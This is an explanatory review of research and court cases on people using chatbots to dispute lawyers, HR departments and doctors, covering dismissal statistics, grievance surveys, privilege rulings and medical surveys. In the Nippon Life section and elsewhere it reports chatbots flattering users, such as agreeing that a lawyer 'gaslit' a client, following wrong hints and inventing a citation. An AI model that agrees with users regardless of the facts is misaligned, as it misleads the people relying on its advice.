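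The dismissal rate can also rise because AI changes who sues. Suppose 100 people would have sued anyway, and AI improves their complaints so that judges dismiss 50 instead of 54. AI also leads 60 other people to sue, and judges dismiss 48 of their complaints. Judges then dismiss 98 of the 160 AI-assisted complaints. That is 61%, compared with 54% without AI, even though AI prevented four dismissals in the first group and led 12 people in the second to bring complaints that survived.

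These numbers are invented to match Cohen-Sasson's gap, but some evidence suggests that new people are suing. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that people with weak cases used to give up because writing a complaint took so much work, or a lawyer might have advised them not to sue. A chatbot does the writing and tends to agree with the user.

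A third possibility is that AI makes the complaints worse. To survive an early challenge, a federal complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can supply citations more easily than facts it was never told. Cohen-Sasson's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to an employer because, under the first two, a person who would have complained anyway is no worse off for using AI.

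Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, had one of the clearer successes with a case that lawyers would not take. He wanted to sue four universities that had rejected his son, alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants. Of the roughly 80 lawyers and legal organisations he approached, some did not want to fight institutions with far more resources and others feared threats, so their refusals were not judgments on the merits of the case. Zhong and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025 and, according to Law360 Pulse, later defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of the suits. The judge had not decided whether the university discriminated, but allowed part of the claim to go forward even though the university's lawyers opposed it.

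### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that hardship and politics could explain much of the rise. Filings were already growing in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt has climbed since. The largest jump came in 2025, when federal agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf dropped cases and lost many of their lawyers.

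Debt explains less of the rise than it first appears to. Borrowers who fall behind become defendants when lenders sue them, and the number of self-represented defendants fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Hardship may still have contributed, because it can also lead people to sue, such as to stop a foreclosure. The retreat of federal agencies could well have pushed some people to bring their own cases, but it cannot explain the rise to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the change of government.

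Earlier hard times brought more self-represented people to court. The Georgetown reply puts the increase in their filings at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts also pointed to the Great Recession, speaking to Law360 Pulse, which cites federal court data showing a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The number in 2025 was 79% above its average before AI, so if hardship is the whole explanation, its effect has been much larger this time.

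The reply also criticises AI detectors, which can perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and wrongly flag writing by people who learned English as a second language. Shah and Levy's check on older complaints addresses much of this criticism, because the detector flagged only one in 800 real court documents from before 2023. Rewording can hide AI text from a detector, but that would make the 18% figure too low. The reply wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from self-represented litigants.

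Tashea asks a narrower question, whether AI brought cases to court that would not otherwise have been filed. He thinks nobody has answered it. The answer also affects how to interpret the dismissal figures. If the new plaintiffs sued because of hardship and AI only helped them write, then weak cases encouraged by AI become a less likely explanation for Cohen-Sasson's gap, and poor advice or poor drafting becomes a more likely one.

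### Workplace grievances in Britain

Most employees who disagree with HR never go to court. In Britain they can submit a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer investigates and decides, and some later take the matter to an employment tribunal. Several surveys have asked employers about grievances written with AI:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin Mitchell, November 2025 | 200 HR professionals | 60% suspected AI in at least one grievance |
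| WorkNest, July 2026 | 921 HR professionals and business leaders at a webinar | 70% had seen an increase in AI-assisted grievances, and 37% a significant one |

The first survey appears in Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025), and the second in WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances*. Irwin Mitchell is a law firm and WorkNest sells employment-law and HR support, so both gain business if employers worry about grievances. WorkNest also surveyed attendees of its own webinar, who may well have had more trouble with grievances than most employers.

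HR professionals told Irwin Mitchell they suspected employees had used AI to write grievances, and nobody checked the documents. The firm's announcement nevertheless opens by stating that 60% of UK businesses had handled grievances "generated by artificial intelligence". One in three HR professionals also reported a tribunal claim or other litigation for which they believed the employee had prepared with AI.

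According to Pinsent Masons' *Rise in AI-driven grievances in UK firms creates new challenges for HR*, the HR magazine *People Management* has reported the same trend, with employment lawyers and HR teams seeing longer and more complex grievances. Like the answers in the two surveys, these are impressions from people who deal with grievances.

In Irwin Mitchell's survey, 52% said that AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve, because the language was too formal or legalistic and personal context was missing. This result may partly reflect which grievances people recognise as AI-drafted. An HR officer who receives 30 pages of legal language will suspect ChatGPT. If another employee uses ChatGPT to cut an angry email down to one clear page, the officer probably won't notice, and so won't count it when answering the survey.

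Neither firm reports how many of these grievances employers upheld. Alice Brakenridge, a consultant at WorkNest, points out that looking professional does not give a complaint more merit. It does not give it less merit either. Elaine Huttley, who heads Irwin Mitchell's employment team, has seen AI get the law wrong, but she more often sees it exaggerate how badly the employer has breached the employee's rights and how much a tribunal might award. An employee with such advice could be right that HR broke a rule and still turn down a fair offer.

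An employer's decision on a grievance would be weak evidence of who was right, because the employer is judging a complaint about itself. Better evidence could come from the tribunals or from Acas, the public body that tries to settle employment disputes before a hearing, if they published outcomes separately for claims prepared with AI. The American court data are a poor substitute because a federal judge can dismiss a badly written complaint without looking into what happened, while a manager who handles a grievance is supposed to find out.

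In research for Brightmine's *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, 48.3% of HR professionals agreed that AI can help employees who are unsure how to raise a concern. A chatbot may, for example, help an employee make a valid complaint about unpaid overtime that the company would otherwise not have heard.

### A client who believed ChatGPT over her lawyer

In most of the lawsuits described so far, the specialist was the opponent's lawyer. Clients also use chatbots to dispute their own lawyers' advice, and one such dispute has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. The account below comes largely from the plaintiff, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, and no court has ruled on it.

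Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits in January 2024. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening the case, he reminded her that she had signed a release that ruled this out. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes Nippon's allegation that she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. ChatGPT also allegedly produced an argument that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, according to the National Law Review.

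On February 13, 2025, the court refused to reopen the case. Dela Torre had filed a new lawsuit against another insurer the day before. Nippon alleges that many more documents followed, that all were written with ChatGPT, and that they included an invented citation. Kalish counts over 60 filings and a subpoena, while Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports 74 documents across two lawsuits. Nippon sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

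The court's decision shows that the lawyer was right on the original question, whatever ChatGPT told her client. If Nippon's account of the prompt is accurate, it was also very one-sided, because the client asked whether her lawyer was manipulating her rather than whether an Illinois court could set aside a signed release. By the earlier calculation, a chatbot's agreement with a prompt like that is weak evidence.

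OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that Dela Torre "was entitled to represent herself" and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her cases was the one to decide whether her arguments were appropriate (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Kalish thinks this is inconsistent with the company's praise of ChatGPT as a helpful legal tool. The two positions are compatible, however, since a legal textbook can be helpful without intending anything. A better reply for Nippon is that OpenAI made the tool and is responsible for it.

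Nippon also accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Kalish points out that Nippon sued under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services seems to fit better. The case was still pending in October 2026. Its outcome will affect who pays when a chatbot's legal advice is wrong. Clients can already sue lawyers for reckless advice, which gives lawyers an incentive to deliver bad news, and a chatbot's developer may not have the same incentive.

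### Whether an opponent can read the conversation

A client who wants a useful second opinion from a chatbot has to give it the facts, and often the lawyer's own letter. A 2026 ruling by Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan, in the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*, has made that risky. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations, and he argued that prosecutors should not be allowed to read them.

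Heppner relied first on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that it did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep what users typed and to disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question, but Heppner had acted on his own initiative, and Claude tells users that it can't give formal legal advice. Sending the results to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

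Heppner also relied on the *work product* doctrine, which protects material prepared for a legal case. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for these reports. If they had told him to use Claude, the ruling on privilege might have been different, because Claude could then have resembled an expert whom a lawyer brings in.

A footnote in the opinion matters most for people who want to check their lawyer's advice. Heppner's lawyers suggested that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff replied that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the protection by sharing it with Claude. On this reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a public chatbot, as Dela Torre allegedly did, may allow the other side to obtain it. Leaving the letter out is safer, but the chatbot will then have less information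 to work with. Getting the lawyer's approval first might solve both problems, but a client who no longer trusts the lawyer is unlikely to ask.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, say the *Heppner* ruling is flawed and threatens the legal help that AI can give. They argue that the same logic would deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. Law firms have reacted by telling clients to be careful what they type, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

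Some people without a lawyer have done better. Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for employment discrimination and retaliation in 2024. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she fell out with her lawyer, then represented herself and used ChatGPT as a drafting tool. Gilbarco's lawyers demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused the demand on February 10, 2026, Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports. Warner had beaten professional lawyers on a point of law, but the ruling decided only what they could see, not whether Gilbarco had discriminated against her.

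A federal court in Colorado reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X* in March. It reasoned that the protection for a lawyer's preparation also covers a self-represented person's work with AI, because that person is "simultaneously the party and the advocate" (quoted in Bean, Kinney & Korman, *AI Discovery After Heppner*). The protection does not cover the name of the AI tool (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

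Under these rulings, someone who dismisses their lawyer and relies on ChatGPT may be able to keep the conversations private, while someone who keeps the lawyer and quietly consults ChatGPT may not. But the rulings are early decisions by individual trial judges, one of them in a criminal case, and other courts may disagree.

### How people on Reddit check legal answers from AI

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for a legal problem of their own. Such posts can show what people did with a chatbot's answer before they acted on it, which court records do not. Most had used ChatGPT, and 77% had asked AI to draft something, such as a letter or a court document. About 15% of the posts concerned employment.

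Only about 17% of the posts mentioned an independent check, such as looking up the law, asking a professional or consulting a second model. In about 20% of the discussions, the person asked other Reddit users for feedback in time to act on it. These figures are minimums because others may have checked without saying so. The most common check that Owens and colleagues describe in detail was comparing several models, which 15 people did. This is better than no check, but models often make the same mistakes.

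The quality of the feedback depended on where people asked. In legal forums, 66% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, and sceptical replies far outnumbered supportive ones. In AI forums, only 11% discussed the substance, and support outnumbered scepticism. But posts in AI forums attracted an average of 38 replies, compared with 2.5 in legal forums. A legal forum is therefore the better place to check what a chatbot says about a dismissal notice, even though fewer people will answer.

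The posts describe about 53 favourable outcomes and 5 adverse ones when sorted by type of opponent, although the paper elsewhere gives the ratio as roughly 20 to 1. These figures can't be compared with the win rates in federal court, because they come from people's own accounts, and someone who has beaten a landlord has more reason to post about it than someone who has lost. The posts do suggest that many disputes end with a letter, without reaching a judge, and so don't appear in court records.

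In one post, a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. The landlord may have seen that the tenant was right, or may have decided that the fee was not worth a fight. Several people reported that a landlord or employer took them seriously for the first time after such a letter. Owens and colleagues suggest that legal language can be effective because it sounds authoritative, even when the claim behind it is unsound. When an HR department gives in to a long grievance to save time, or a court dismisses a lawsuit, the outcome does not show who was right.

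People reported a favourable outcome in 26% of disputes with a person who had a lawyer, compared with 50% of disputes with a person without a lawyer and 46% of disputes with a company or institution. Lawyers may catch weak arguments that other opponents let pass, but people who hire lawyers may also have stronger cases to begin with.

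## Surveys and interviews on patients who bring search results or AI answers to doctors

Patients have been bringing printouts from the internet to their doctors for more than 25 years, so medicine has the longest record of specialists dealing with informed laypeople. Most of that record is surveys and interviews in which doctors or patients describe what happened. These can show whether a doctor changed a decision and how both sides felt, but rarely whether the doctor or the patient was right.

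### What doctors did when patients asked for something

*The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (Murray, Lo and colleagues, 2003) reports the most detailed survey of decisions, and one of the oldest. The survey covered 1,050 US physicians between November 2000 and February 2001. It found that 85% had seen a patient bring internet material to a visit, although 59% said that fewer than a fifth of their patients had done so.

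The researchers asked about half of the physicians to describe the last time a patient brought them material, and 430 could do so. These physicians judged the material very accurate in 8% of cases and somewhat accurate in 66%. They thought that 90% of the patients wanted an opinion on it. Some patients also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral to a specialist (13%).

The physicians said they did what the patient wanted completely in 23% of cases and partly in 59%. That makes the patients sound very persuasive, but about half of them had asked only for an opinion, which is easy to give. Patients who wanted something done were much less likely to get all of it:

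| | Did it completely | Did it partly | Did not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| Patient wanted only an opinion | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| Patient wanted a test, referral or change of medication | 9% | 69% | 22% |
| Physician thought the request inappropriate | 4% | 59% | 37% |
| Physician did not think so | 32% | 59% | 9% |

Physicians agreed at least partly to 63% of the requests they considered inappropriate. Based on the numbers behind the table, this happened in about 81 of 401 visits, or one in five. They refused about 25 requests that they did not consider inappropriate, roughly a third as many.

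"Partly" could describe many different responses. A patient who asks for a brain scan might get a blood test, or a promise to reconsider in a month. Also, only the physicians judged whether requests were appropriate, so a request for a test that the physician wrongly thought unnecessary counted as inappropriate.

Murray and colleagues suggest that physicians gave in to protect the relationship or to save time. The physicians' answers fit this explanation. Of those who refused, 59% said the material had made the visit less efficient, compared with 27% of those who agreed completely. Of those who refused, 27% also reported a worse relationship with the patient, compared with none of those who agreed completely.

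Physicians had no objection to about two thirds of the requests, but this does not show that patients were right about two thirds of the time. Nobody asked the physicians whether they would have ordered the same test anyway, so some requests may have matched what the doctor already planned and involved no disagreement.

### How feeling challenged coloured the answers

About 17% of the physicians felt that the patient was challenging their authority. These physicians refused 34% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. But once Murray and colleagues controlled for other factors, feeling challenged no longer predicted refusal. The factors that predicted refusal were the physician's belief that the request was inappropriate or the material inaccurate, and the physician's type of specialty.

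This suggests that physicians did not refuse simply out of wounded pride, which is mildly reassuring. However, a physician who feels insulted may judge the request more harshly in the first place, and the analysis could not detect that.

Feeling challenged had a much clearer link with how physicians rated the visit. Of those who felt challenged, 35% said the relationship had got worse, compared with 3% of the others. They were also more likely to say that the quality of care (17% compared with 3%) and the patient's health (13% compared with 2%) had suffered.

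These figures may mean that an argument leads to worse care, for example because the doctor stops listening, or that an annoyed doctor remembers the whole visit as bad. A survey of doctors alone cannot show which explanation is right, and Murray and colleagues had no medical records to check the answers against.

Most of the physicians were not annoyed. Overall, 38% thought the material had improved their relationship with the patient, 8% thought it had harmed the relationship, and the rest saw no difference. Three quarters thought it had made no difference to the patient's health.

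### What happens when doctors discuss the material or dismiss it

For *The effect of Dr Google on doctor–patient encounters in primary care*, Van Riel, Auwerx and colleagues (2017) surveyed 718 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, who looked up health information online. After a search, 57% usually or always had more confidence in their general practitioner, and 5% had less. People who searched more often were more likely to report less confidence, but the link was weak.

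Searching also changed whether people went to the doctor. About 26% said that after searching they were usually or always more likely to see the GP than they had intended, and 14% said they usually or always dropped a planned visit. The researchers did not know what was wrong with the respondents, so they could not say which of these decisions were sensible.

Van Riel and colleagues also interviewed nine GPs. Eight described benefits, such as an easier conversation about the patient's worries and, sometimes, help with the diagnosis. Seven did not think that searching affected patients' confidence in them. They assumed that patients who kept coming still had confidence in them. That is probably true, but GPs no longer see patients who lost confidence after searching and went elsewhere.

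*Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) covers 18 studies published between 2003 and 2015, mostly from the patient's perspective. *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients* (Lu and Schulz, 2024) covers 22 studies of physicians' views. Both reviews, like the two surveys, suggest that open discussion tends to preserve trust and that dismissal harms it.

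Lu and Schulz describe two ways doctors respond. Some look at the material with the patient, explain where it does or does not apply, and suggest better websites. One cardiologist said he goes straight to his computer when a patient mentions something he has never heard of, and sometimes changes his practice as a result. Other doctors refuse to discuss the material or belittle it. A gynaecologist described telling patients to "forget it all and listen to what I'm saying".

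Many doctors' reactions to patients' research depend on the patient. Canadian family physicians welcomed patients who wanted to understand a diagnosis, but became frustrated with those who had already decided on one. In three surveys, from South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, about 20% of doctors felt that informed patients challenged or undermined their authority.

When doctors dismiss what patients have read, patients respond by hiding it, which doctors may not notice. In the studies that Tan and Goonawardene reviewed, the most common reason for not mentioning a search was fear of how the doctor would react. Some patients asked questions based on what they had found without saying where it came from, and others silently checked the doctor's advice against it. Doctors' reports of how often patients bring internet material therefore leave out many patients who have some.

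The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks because the sources overlap. Murray's survey of physicians is one of the 22 studies that Lu and Schulz reviewed, and a companion survey of patients is one of Tan and Goonawardene's 18. Trust may also precede open discussion rather than result from it. Tan and Goonawardene report that when Schrank and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients in Vienna, those who already had a good relationship with their doctor mostly saw the doctor's reaction as positive, even when the doctor was evasive or openly critical. To show that discussion itself preserves trust, researchers would have to train some randomly chosen doctors to discuss patients' findings, then compare their patients' trust with that of other doctors' patients.

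### Whether searching leads to unnecessary tests

If doctors give in to keep the peace, patients' searches could lead to tests that nobody needs. Arruda, Ayoub and colleagues (2025), in *Consulting “Dr. Google”*, looked for signs of this at a large public teaching hospital in São Paulo. They questioned 200 patients in 2019, before ChatGPT, and 92 physicians. They define *defensive medicine* as a practice that includes ordering unnecessary tests to satisfy patients and avoid conflict, and report that 65.2% of the physicians practised it. (The term more often refers to tests that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits.)

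The 65.2% combines the physicians who said they partly granted a patient's request (57.6%) with those who said they granted it completely (7.6%). It does not measure defensive medicine, because some of these physicians had considered the request appropriate, and a doctor who orders a reasonable test because a patient suggested it is not practising defensive medicine.

The other answers allow a rough correction. Of the 92 physicians, 51 did not consider patients' requests appropriate and 32 said they had refused. If all 32 refusals came from those 51 physicians, the other 19, or 21% of the sample, must have granted a request they thought inappropriate. If none of the refusals came from the 51, the share would be 55%. The true figure lies between the two, provided that the physicians had the same requests in mind when they answered both questions.

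The corrected figure does not show why the physicians agreed. Arruda and colleagues did not ask them whether they wanted to avoid a conflict, save time or reassure an anxious patient. The study also had no comparison with patients who had not searched, although patients asked for unnecessary tests long before the internet. About six in ten of the physicians believed that internet information raises the cost of healthcare, but this is their opinion rather than a count of tests.

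The study is therefore reasonable evidence that doctors often grant requests they disagree with, as Murray and colleagues had found two decades earlier. It does not show how many of those requests came from searching, or how many fewer tests patients would have had if they had not searched.

When patients showed doctors what they had found, 38.5% felt that they got a better explanation of their illness, while 16% disagreed. Some patients may bring a printout mainly to get the doctor to talk for longer.

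### How many people now ask a chatbot

Chatbots are now a common source of health advice, along with search engines. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29% asked chatbots at least monthly, compared with 17% in an earlier KFF poll.

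The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and found a similar total of 34%. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 22% use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. The second group is more relevant here because its members already have a diagnosis that the chatbot could contradict. In KFF's spring poll, 13% of adults had given an AI tool personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes.

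Neither organisation reports how often the chatbot disagreed with the doctor or what people did next. The 22% therefore does not measure how many Americans dispute their doctor's diagnosis, and most people in that group may have just wanted a word explained.

A KFF poll found that 58% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health later saw a doctor or another provider. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI in this way, and 21% of the age group had done so without following up. More than half of the young users therefore acted on the chatbot's advice, or ignored it, without a professional's opinion. The poll did not distinguish between problems such as a cold, where this could be harmless, and symptoms such as chest pain, where it could be dangerous.

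PBS reports that roughly two in ten chatbot users said they turned to one partly because they had felt ignored or dismissed by a health care provider. Patients who bring AI answers to doctors may therefore have trusted doctors less even before they used a chatbot.

### When the chatbot agrees with the doctor, and when it does not

The best account of what patients do with a chatbot's answer comes from China. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 adults who had asked AI about their symptoms, then surveyed another 546.

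When the chatbot's answer matched the doctor's, patients tended to trust the doctor more. One patient with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but both the chatbot and the doctor attributed the pain to recent meals. This agreement made the doctor's diagnosis easier for the patient to accept. Other patients used a chatbot after a rushed appointment to understand why the doctor had ordered a test, and became less suspicious that the doctor was overprescribing.

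Most disagreements were small, such as a different choice of medicine, and patients usually responded by asking their doctor a question or seeing another doctor. They rarely rejected doctors altogether. Ding and Wang conclude that AI may support patients' trust in doctors rather than undermine medical authority.

The survey supports this only modestly. On five-point scales, people who rated the agreement between AI and their doctors one point higher rated their trust in doctors 0.15 points higher, after allowing for how well AI had helped them understand the diagnosis and how good they thought it was. Respondents answered everything in one questionnaire at one time, so the whole pattern could arise because people who are generally positive about healthcare give higher ratings on every question. The chatbot conversation and the doctor's visit did not have to concern the same illness. Everyone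 in the survey had also seen a health professional in the past six months, so it left out anyone who had lost faith in health professionals and stopped seeing them.

Madanay and colleagues' lung scan experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, and in it the AI's agreement did not measurably raise people's opinion of the radiologist. The results may differ partly because the patients in China had chosen to consult a chatbot and were describing their own illnesses.

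An AI's agreement with a doctor may also be weaker evidence than patients think. A patient who asks whether the doctor's diagnosis is right gives the model a strong hint, and Afolabi and colleagues found that models usually followed hints even when the hints were wrong. Patients would learn more by describing their symptoms first and mentioning the diagnosis later.

Cancer patients in Turkey used chatbots in much the same way. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) is based on July 2026 interviews with 20 people diagnosed in the previous six months. They used chatbots to explain reports, check whether side effects were normal, and prepare questions for the oncologist. A 42-year-old woman learned that she had breast cancer by uploading her biopsy report to a chatbot before any doctor had spoken to her.

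These patients generally treated the doctor's word as final. One woman came to trust the chatbot more after its answers had matched her doctor's several times. She was relying on a kind of track record, as Goldman recommended, but she used the doctor's answers as the standard of correctness. Such a record can show that a chatbot usually agrees with the doctor, but it doesn't help the patient decide which of them to believe when they differ.

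Doctors' reactions varied. One patient showed his doctor what the AI had told him, and the doctor threw the paper down and said that ChatGPT should examine him. Another patient's doctor was positive and said he used AI himself when necessary. Some patients kept quiet because they expected to be judged. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees also hid their use of AI and presented its suggestions as their own thoughts, while those who told their doctors generally got fuller explanations. But patients probably choose which doctors to tell, so the fuller explanations don't show that a hostile doctor would have reacted well.

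Alemdar and colleagues recruited patients who had come to an oncology clinic for treatment or follow-up, and an oncologist interviewed them. A patient who had turned down chemotherapy on a chatbot's advice would have been less likely to be at the clinic, and less likely to admit it to an oncologist.

### A suspected case of shingles and a tooth that stayed in

Two of Ding and Wang's interviews describe a real disagreement between a chatbot and a clinician. In the first, a patient had radiating pain, and the chatbot suggested it could be shingles, a viral infection of the nerves that usually causes a rash. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause this kind of pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The patient lost trust in the first doctor.

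The chatbot helped here by raising a possibility that the first doctor had apparently set aside. But the first doctor was not necessarily wrong to recommend the examination, since checking for breast disease can be sensible even if the patient turns out not to have it.

In the second case, a patient with recurrent gum disease had a sudden toothache late at night, and a chatbot suggested that irrigation (rinsing out the infected area) might relieve it. The next day the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of this and asked whether they could try irrigation first. The dentist agreed that irrigation could bring relief and did that instead.

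The chatbot helped the patient name an alternative to extraction, when otherwise the patient would probably have had to either accept it or refuse. The dentist also learned about a fear that had not come up before. Ding and Wang present this as a success, and it may have been, but they report only that the dentist changed the plan, not whether the tooth lasted. If the infection came back and spread, the chatbot would seem to have helped a frightened patient put off necessary treatment.

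Such cases cannot show how often chatbots help or harm, however many there are. Ding and Wang deliberately chose interviewees with varied experiences, so one serious disagreement among 48 people does not mean that 2% of patients have one. Chatbots also have so many users that even rare events produce plenty of stories. A third of American adults is more than 80 million people. If a chatbot saved one user in a million and led another one in a million to refuse treatment they needed, journalists could find about 80 cases of each. They could find just as many cases of chatbots saving people if chatbots did far more harm than good.

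To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count all the patients whose chatbot disagreed with their doctor, including those who followed the doctor's advice anyway. They would also need a separate check on who was right, which these surveys lack.

### Which lessons carry over to offices

The medical findings probably apply best to disputes with outside lawyers and accountants, because clients, like patients, can refuse a specialist's advice but cannot make the specialist act. A chief executive can overrule an in-house accountant and also affects the accountant's pay. Patients had no such power over physicians, yet physicians gave in at least partly to most of the requests they thought inappropriate. In-house specialists therefore seem likely to give in to their bosses even more often, except where a law or a professional licence gives them a firm reason to refuse. This is an inference,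 since none of these researchers studied employees.

An employee who disputes an HR ruling has less power than a patient, and changing jobs is harder than changing doctors. HR officers may therefore feel less pressure to compromise than physicians do, and may dismiss a good argument with few consequences for themselves.

The consequences also fall on different people. Doctors let competent adults refuse treatment, even when the doctor thinks refusing is a mistake, because the body is the patient's own. A manager who rejects the accountant's advice risks the company's money, and perhaps the jobs of people who had no say. A patient's wishes are therefore a good reason for a dentist to try irrigation first, but a manager's wishes are a poor reason for an accountant to record an expense incorrectly.

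Compromise is safer when someone can reverse it. The dentist could still pull the tooth a month later. A company that wants to try a manager's idea for a bonus scheme could run it in one team for a quarter and keep the finance department's plan available. A tax deduction leaves less room for compromise, because claiming even part of an invalid deduction is an error.

Of the findings from medicine, the advice to discuss the material openly probably applies best to the workplace, because it depends less on who makes the final decision. Employees, like patients, have reason to hide that an argument came from a chatbot, so an accountant who wants to see a manager's chatbot conversation should ask without sneering at it. The medical research suggests that this would protect their working relationship. The surveys did not measure the quality of decisions, so they do not show whether the two would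 reach better ones.

Employers should also be careful with specialists' own accounts of such disputes. The physicians who felt challenged described the whole visit much more negatively, including its effect on the patient's health. HR officers who say AI-written grievances are harder to resolve may be right, but some may be describing how it felt to receive one.

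## Workplace surveys and reports on how decisions change

To find out how chatbots change decisions inside companies, researchers would have to record disputes as they happen, note when someone overrules a specialist, and check later who was right. Such field studies are scarce, and none of the surveys, interviews and experiments discussed below followed a dispute to its outcome. The Krafton court case did, but it covers only one dispute. Most of the other evidence is people's descriptions of their own workplaces, which can show that a change happens somewhere, and occasionally how common it is, but not whether decisions got better.

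### Whether people still ask a person first

ELMO surveyed 1,068 Australian employees between January and June 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, one in seven turned to AI for work advice before asking a manager or colleague. Another 42% went to a person first, and 44% said it depended on the task. *Human Resources Director* had described the one in seven as employees who trust AI over colleagues, which is a stronger claim, since someone may ask Claude first because it is late at night and still believe the accountant over Claude the next day.

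Other surveys produced much higher figures. In May, Fortune (2025) reported that around 40% of employees said they relied more on ChatGPT than on their manager to answer questions about work. The careers site Resume Now found that 97% had asked ChatGPT for advice instead of their boss. Much of the gap comes from the questions:

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
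| Resume Now | Have asked ChatGPT instead of their boss | 97% |
| Poll reported by Fortune | Rely more on ChatGPT than on their manager | about 40% |
| ELMO | Ask AI before a manager or colleague | about 14% |

Someone who asked ChatGPT once how to word an awkward email but otherwise always asks the boss would count in the first row but not in the others. The samples also differ, and Resume Now and ELMO sell products to people who worry about work. ELMO's figure is the most useful of the three because it covers the order in which people consult AI and a "manager or colleague". But a manager or colleague may not be a specialist, so the figure doesn't show how many employees consult a chatbot before the accountant or HR.

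Interviews give a better idea of why people put off asking for help. Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, interviewed 18 employees of a global technology company in the summer of 2024. The employees often needed help from people in other occupations, but they didn't always know whom to ask, and some were afraid of seeming unprepared. Each employee then put a real work problem to a tool in which GPT-4 played a designer, an engineer, a machine-learning researcher and a fourth agent that summed up.

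The employees said they valued colleagues who challenged their thinking, and they wanted the tool to do the same. But they trusted its suggestions mainly when these matched solutions they already had in mind. When the tool suggested something unfamiliar, they wanted sources or an explanation. That caution is reasonable, but it means a chatbot may be better at reassuring people than at correcting them. The tool was also not designed to argue, because Adavi and colleagues had instructed its agents to build on one another's replies in the spirit of "yes, and".

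Participants imagined using such a tool to prepare for conversations with colleagues, but worried that they would have fewer of those conversations. Both could happen. An accountant, for example, may get fewer but better questions. That would be good if the missing questions were the easy ones, but bad if a manager stopped asking whenever the chatbot sounded certain. The study recorded what people expected after one session, so it can't show which is more common.

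Consulting a specialist later can also change what the specialist is asked to do. An accountant who hears about a plan in its first week can suggest a different one, but if the manager has already worked it out with ChatGPT and shown it to the board, the accountant can only object. This change in role is an inference, but it may matter more than the number of questions specialists are asked.

### Managers who act on a chatbot's word

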